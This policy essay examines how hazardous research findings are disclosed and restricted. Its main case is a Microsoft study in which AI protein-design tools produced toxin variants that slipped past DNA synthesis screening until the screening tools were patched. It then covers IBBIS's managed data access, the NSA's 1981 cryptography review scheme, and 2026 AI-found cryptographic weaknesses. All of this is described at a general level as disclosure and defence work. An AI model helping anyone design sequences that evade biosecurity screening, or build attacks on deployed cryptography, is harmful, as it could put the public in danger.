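In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used open-source tools to generate thousands of versions of ricin, a potent toxin, and asked DNA companies to screen them. Almost all the versions passed. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, four companies took part in this first test, but Microsoft names only Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies.

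The full study covered 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins. The team generated more than 70,000 variants and used software to predict which ones would keep the original protein's shape, and so perhaps its function. Nobody made the variants, so it is not known how many would be toxic.

Detection before the fix varied widely among screening tools. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged about 23% of the variants, and that average detection reached 72% after most suppliers had upgraded their software. The Tech reports that the patched software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. The two figures may cover different sets of sequences. The researchers cared most about the variants that were most likely to work, and missing a variant that doesn't work does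 no harm.

The fix has held up fairly well. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four patched tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. But the researchers expect sequence-based screening to become less effective as AI tools get better at designing working proteins that resemble nothing in nature.

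### From private warning to publication

The team first told the people who could fix the problem. Horvitz approached the heads of the DNA companies and quietly showed an early paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government. One was Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, who told Horvitz at the workshop, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

From then on, the team followed disclosure practices from computer security. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom they could safely tell. The team decided to tell people who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since secrecy would not protect against them.

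According to Wittmann, all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The team then spent months checking whether the fix worked for proteins other than ricin. Around July 2024, it told the consortium's members about the weakness and where to get the updated software.

Telling the whole industry at once made sense because the companies' software had similar weaknesses. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a flaw in one screening tool often affects the others, which is less typical of ordinary software. If one company had fixed its product and announced the fix, attackers would have learned how to get past its competitors' tools.

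Microsoft delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted the fix, instead of setting a deadline, such as the 90 days that is usual for software flaws. Waiting is safer for the public if the companies cooperate, as they did here, but a slow or stubborn company could have held up the paper indefinitely.

Deciding what to publish took the team much longer than the repairs. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts it consulted wanted everything published so that other people could build better defences. Others thought nothing should be shared because the possible consequences were too severe. The team's December 2024 preprint left out a lot.

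*Science* pushed the team to share more. According to The Tech, the journal rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz recalls that the peer reviewers asked for sensitive details the team had withheld. The team then proposed that a permanent gatekeeper hold those details, and the editors accepted. The final paper also contained much information missing from the preprint.

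A journal has leverage in such a dispute because it can refuse a paper that the authors want to publish. *Nature* had used less of this leverage when it published the Coscientist paper without the full code. The arrangement at *Science* at least gave later researchers somewhere to apply for access. But it depended on the authors wanting to publish in *Science*, and a company that publishes its evaluations on its own website doesn't need a journal's approval.

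### Who gets the data

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the data. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a working group organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, and the World Economic Forum. IBBIS opened in February 2024 to house a free-standing project to give DNA companies everywhere a basic screening system, so it already knew the field of DNA synthesis screening.

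Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure for getting access. A researcher applies to IBBIS with a name, an affiliation and the intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. A successful applicant signs a usage agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality, and then receives the material.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, described three tiers of restricted material on the podcast. The first is the rewritten protein sequences. The second adds the record of which sequences the screening software caught, which would make it more useful to an attacker. The third is the code that produced the sequences. Someone building new screening software might need the first two tiers but not the code.

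The authors chose what to restrict by asking how much each item would help an attacker who could already download the open-source tools. This is a better test than asking whether the item is "sensitive", because it makes the authors explain what harm they expect, and it also let them publish more. MIT's faculty committee had found the word "sensitive" too vague.

Alexanian wants most applicants to succeed. The rules focus on grounds for refusal, and someone from a recognised institution with a reason for wanting the data should qualify easily. Applicants without an institution can explain why. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants a list of reasons and let them reply.

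It is hard to tell how well this works in practice, because neither Microsoft's launch announcement nor the July 2026 study gives the number of requests that IBBIS has granted or refused. A high approval rate could mean that the applicants were suitable or that the checks were weak, but the counts would at least show whether anyone outside the original team was using the data.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and sharing the material permanently. The endowment is modelled on a Stanford study of AI that is funded for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over.

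IBBIS can also lift the restrictions "when risks subside", but Microsoft does not explain how anyone would decide that they had. One obvious time would be after companies have adopted screening that catches these sequences. But the data might still be dangerous if other companies screen badly or not at all, so the restrictions could last a very long time.

### Checks that Microsoft does not control

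The main advantage over most company evaluations is that Microsoft no longer decides who may examine its evidence. A scientist who thinks the study exaggerated the danger or the success of the repair can ask IBBIS for the data. By contrast, Anthropic itself decided that a parliamentary committee could not have METR's unredacted report.

Microsoft has already paid IBBIS, so it also can't cut next year's fee to punish IBBIS for helping a critic. An evaluator that relies on repeat contracts lacks this protection. IBBIS might still hope for other support from Microsoft, but the programme itself should not depend on that support.

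Others have begun to use this or a similar arrangement. The July 2026 study appeared in a different journal, and IBBIS also holds its hazardous data. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing a similar process with other people who had hazardous data. Wittmann hopes that the next team will not need another year and a half, since it will have an example to follow.

However, the 12 people behind the original project wrote the July study with one newcomer, so it is not an independent check on the first study. They may have been the right people to do it, but the case for a custodian is stronger if the custodian gives access to someone whose reputation does not depend on the original result.

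The arrangement might suit some material from AI evaluations. Active Site did not post the transcripts from its laboratory trial, and a custodian could give them to researchers with no connection to the people who ran it. The custodian could also hold the forty dangerous questions from the invented university benchmark, so that the sponsor would not decide who saw them.

But the Paraphrase Project was an easier case than many evaluations would be. The weakness was in other companies' screening software, so Microsoft had little reason to hide it and got credit for helping to fix it. A company whose own unreleased model gives good advice on growing a virus has much more reason to hide that. It could refuse to deposit the evidence unless a law or its contract with the evaluator required it to.

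### Cost, accountability and copying

The endowment protects IBBIS from pressure, but few evaluators could afford one. Microsoft's announcement does not give the amount. Answering requests forever must cost far more than putting files on a website, and most university grants end after a few years. If every team had to endow its own collection, only rich companies could use a custodian, and their data would get the most careful treatment. A shared fund from governments and foundations would be fairer and would help smaller teams whose results embarrass those companies.

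Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, helped write the paper, so a critic who wants to show that the patches work less well than it reports must apply to the organisation of one of its authors. Several other authors work for companies that make or use screening software. Microsoft's announcement does not name the committee's members or say who appoints them, and it isn't clear whether authors help decide requests. A rejected applicant can reply to IBBIS, but Microsoft mentions no appeal to anyone else.

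These problems would be easy to fix. Like the new federal review body for risky biology, IBBIS could publish its committee members' names and an annual report listing the number of requests, the refusals and the reasons for them. Researchers could stay out of decisions about data from their own studies, and someone unconnected to IBBIS could hear appeals.

The confidentiality promise should also state clearly that it covers the sequences and the code but not a critic's conclusions. Microsoft's summary doesn't specify what an approved researcher may publish. Universities may have trouble with the promise too, because under rules like MIT's on student nondisclosure agreements, a professor might get the data and be unable to share it with a doctoral student.

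Export law could also cause difficulty, as it did for the H5N1 teams. Microsoft did not discuss in its announcement whether applicants in some countries would need a licence.

Once IBBIS has sent someone the files, it can't get them back. The agreement gives it grounds to act against a person who leaks them, but that wouldn't undo the leak. An approved researcher could also be careless or have a laptop stolen. Every approval adds to this risk, so if a custodian readily gives critics access, as it should, the data will gradually become less secure.

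An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the decision to withhold the software was further evidence that such defences are weak. This is partly fair, because someone skilled enough to rebuild the team's software from open-source tools does not need the restricted copy. Beal's rule about whom to tell reflects this. The restrictions mainly slow down people with less skill. That still seems worth doing because, if IBBIS is as accommodating as Alexanian intends, honest researchers need only fill in an application form.

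Some researchers may not need a copy of the data at all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends letting more people use risky tools through an online interface, with oversight, to combine wide access with security. IBBIS could apply the same idea to data. A company with new screening software could send it to IBBIS, which would run it on the restricted sequences and return only the detection rate. SecureBio already does something similar when it tests a company's model and reports only the overall score.

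This would not suit a critic who suspects mistakes in the sequences and needs to read them. It would also require staff and computers, and IBBIS would have to run the software on machines with no outside connection so that the software could not send the sequences to its maker. But it would make many of the copies unnecessary, and IBBIS could repeat the test whenever a company updated its software. Diggans would like the whole study repeated about every six months, since the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out.

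## Cryptography: voluntary review in 1981 and restricted findings in 2026

Decades before IBBIS opened, cryptographers had a system for reviewing sensitive papers before publication. In 1981 a committee made up mostly of American academics recommended that people writing about codes voluntarily send their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. In 2026 the agency again tried to influence research on codes, this time discoveries that belonged to AI companies.

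### How the NSA came to read professors' papers

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most serious work on codes, in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Researchers at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a code that much of the internet later relied on. The NSA worried that open research would help foreign governments write codes it couldn't read, or find weaknesses in American ones.

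The first attempts to control cryptography research went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing privately, warned an engineering society that its meetings on cryptography might break arms export rules. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. Under the order, Davida could have gone to prison for describing his invention, but the government withdrew it within months, after a public protest.

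The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked for talks with academics. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Most of its members came from universities and from professional societies in mathematics, computing and engineering, but the NSA's chief lawyer also had a seat. The agency had favoured a law making review compulsory, but in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system.

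Under the scheme, the NSA would tell researchers which subjects it wanted to see, defined as narrowly as possible. A professor who had found a faster way to break a type of code, for example, would send the agency the manuscript. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and as much explanation as secrecy allowed. If the professor disagreed, a panel of five people with security clearances could advise on the dispute. The NSA's director would choose two, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Neither the professor nor the journal had to follow the advice of the NSA or the panel.

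Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought the NSA had not shown that open research would harm it, and that banks and ordinary people needed good codes to protect their data. He also expected even voluntary review to discourage people from entering the field. He pointed out that cryptography overlaps with so much other mathematics and computer science that nobody could restrict it neatly. He believed the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

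Authors probably sent the NSA about 200 papers in the scheme's first years, and the agency probably objected to fewer than ten. These figures suggest that the reviewers were restrained, but they are a much poorer guide to whether the scheme caught dangerous work, because authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit.

The scheme faded without a formal end. Cryptography grew into an international field with its own conferences and tight deadlines, and foreign authors had no reason to consult the NSA. Under White House policy from 1985, federal agencies also had to either classify the research they funded or leave it unrestricted. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

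### Two sets of discoveries in 2026

Anthropic openly published its first AI-assisted attacks on cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published more results, on the lattice mathematics behind some other cryptographic schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

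The discoveries that alarmed the government are separate and unpublished. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

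The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and neither company confirmed or denied the request.

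In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and had been consulting it about "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards.

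The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, but the reason for withholding the dates is less obvious. Although a rival might learn from the dates how quickly AI was improving at this work, the public could also use them to judge how promptly the companies had reported their findings.

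### Whether the research stopped

A Reuters report the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), went further than the Times. Two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and give the agency the first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

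*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA replied publicly on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta, 2026).

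The NSA probably did ask. Several news organisations reported the request, and the agency issued a general denial when it could have issued a specific one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this work is done and "who sees what when". It is harder to know how much research stopped, or whether the companies would have stopped some of it anyway.

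### Disclosure and discovery

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the joint statement. She welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She thought researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess it and protect themselves. But she opposed slowing discovery itself, because people trust modern codes largely on the strength of decades of failed open attempts to break them, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers.

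The distinction is sound in principle but hard to maintain. Cryptographers usually make progress by reading about one attack and improving it or finding a defence. If only a small team may read about the attack, everyone else's research on it slows down, even if nobody has forbidden that research.

After the companies cited Goldwasser in their statement, Anthropic restricted research directly. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay dated 8 December by a University of Michigan cryptographer, describes the new rules. Customers may not use Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used codes, or to solve the mathematical problems that make those codes secure. The safeguards apply even to security researchers approved under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may block permitted work, including the design of new codes and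 some research in number theory and computational complexity, which is close to the overlap Davida warned about in 1981.

Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But cryptographers are such a small share of its users that the rule could still affect a large part of their work. Grubbs had already heard from colleagues that models were refusing ordinary academic requests that the same models would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He fears that large technology companies will negotiate exceptions, while small firms and independent researchers go without.

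Some restriction still seems reasonable. Replacing a code takes much longer than patching an ordinary software flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer. If a commercial model could find the same weaknesses for anyone who asked, attackers might exploit them well before organisations replaced the affected codes. That risk is a reason to block a narrow set of requests for a limited time, with exceptions for researchers vetted by someone other than the company. A permanent rule that also covered vetted researchers would be much harder to justify.

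### Who could refuse

Under the voluntary review system of 1981, a professor who made a discovery in cryptography owned it. The NSA could ask for changes to the paper, but the professor could refuse, publish it and carry on working with a pencil and a university computer. Other academics could read the paper and repeat the work. Even if the professor agreed not to publish, someone at another university could make the same discovery independently.

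In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI hold both the findings and the unreleased models that produced them, so academics who have not seen the findings cannot choose to publish them. To rediscover a finding, an academic may need a similarly capable model, and the companies are adding safeguards against that use. In 1981 the NSA needed the cooperation of hundreds of authors and editors, but now it could stop much of the leading American work by persuading three companies.

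The companies could presumably refuse too, since nobody has published a legal order requiring them to pause. But they have many other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. They may also have good reasons of their own to agree, such as believing the findings are dangerous. Outsiders can't easily tell which reasons mattered, because the request and reply were private.

IBM and the NSA once kept a similar secret. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They made the cipher resistant to it and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. During the about 16 years it stayed secret, designers elsewhere, unaware of the attack, produced ciphers that were vulnerable to it.

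The new secret is unlikely to last nearly as long. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones. If that is roughly right, a Chinese laboratory might find the same weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced their codes. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His argument is strong against a long ban on research but weaker against a short delay in publishing, which could still give defenders a useful head start.

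### What outside academics can check

So far, academics have no public role in checking the restricted findings. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, has been briefed, and British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. The companies have not named any independent cryptographer who has examined the work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries weaken or break them. Without those details, speculation became increasingly dire.

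Outsiders had to work out from clues which type of code was affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's notice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or significantly weaker than people had thought. On 7 December The New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern, according to Grubbs. Refusing to name the type of code probably gave the public little protection, because foreign intelligence agencies can read the same notice, and it left ordinary organisations unsure which systems to replace first.

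How much academics could help depended on what the companies found. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains the difference using the July attacks. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could confirm that it recovered keys. The AES result was a subtler speed improvement, which is much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem means what its authors think it does.

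If the restricted attack works in practice, the companies could demonstrate it without revealing the method. Academics could create new keys, keep the private halves and send the companies the public halves. If the companies returned the correct private keys, the academics could announce that the code was broken. The companies have said there is no immediate threat, though, which suggests that the attack may not yet work on full-size keys. They could demonstrate it on smaller ones, but experts would then have to judge how the difficulty grows with key size, which would probably require reading the mathematics.

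Another option is the zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser helped invent. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a company could use one to show that it has a valid attack of a given speed. Preparing one for a long, complicated mathematical argument could be very difficult, and academics would still need to agree on exactly what the company was proving.

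A simpler answer would be to revive the five-person committee from 1981 and let it read the findings in confidence. The National Academy of Sciences could again nominate its members. The committee could report which codes are affected, how urgent the danger is, and whether the companies are withholding more than they need to. Its members would have to be free to publish that judgement even if the NSA or the companies disliked it. Security clearances would be a problem, because many of the best cryptographers are not American. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers already risk losing access to their own work if the government classifies it.
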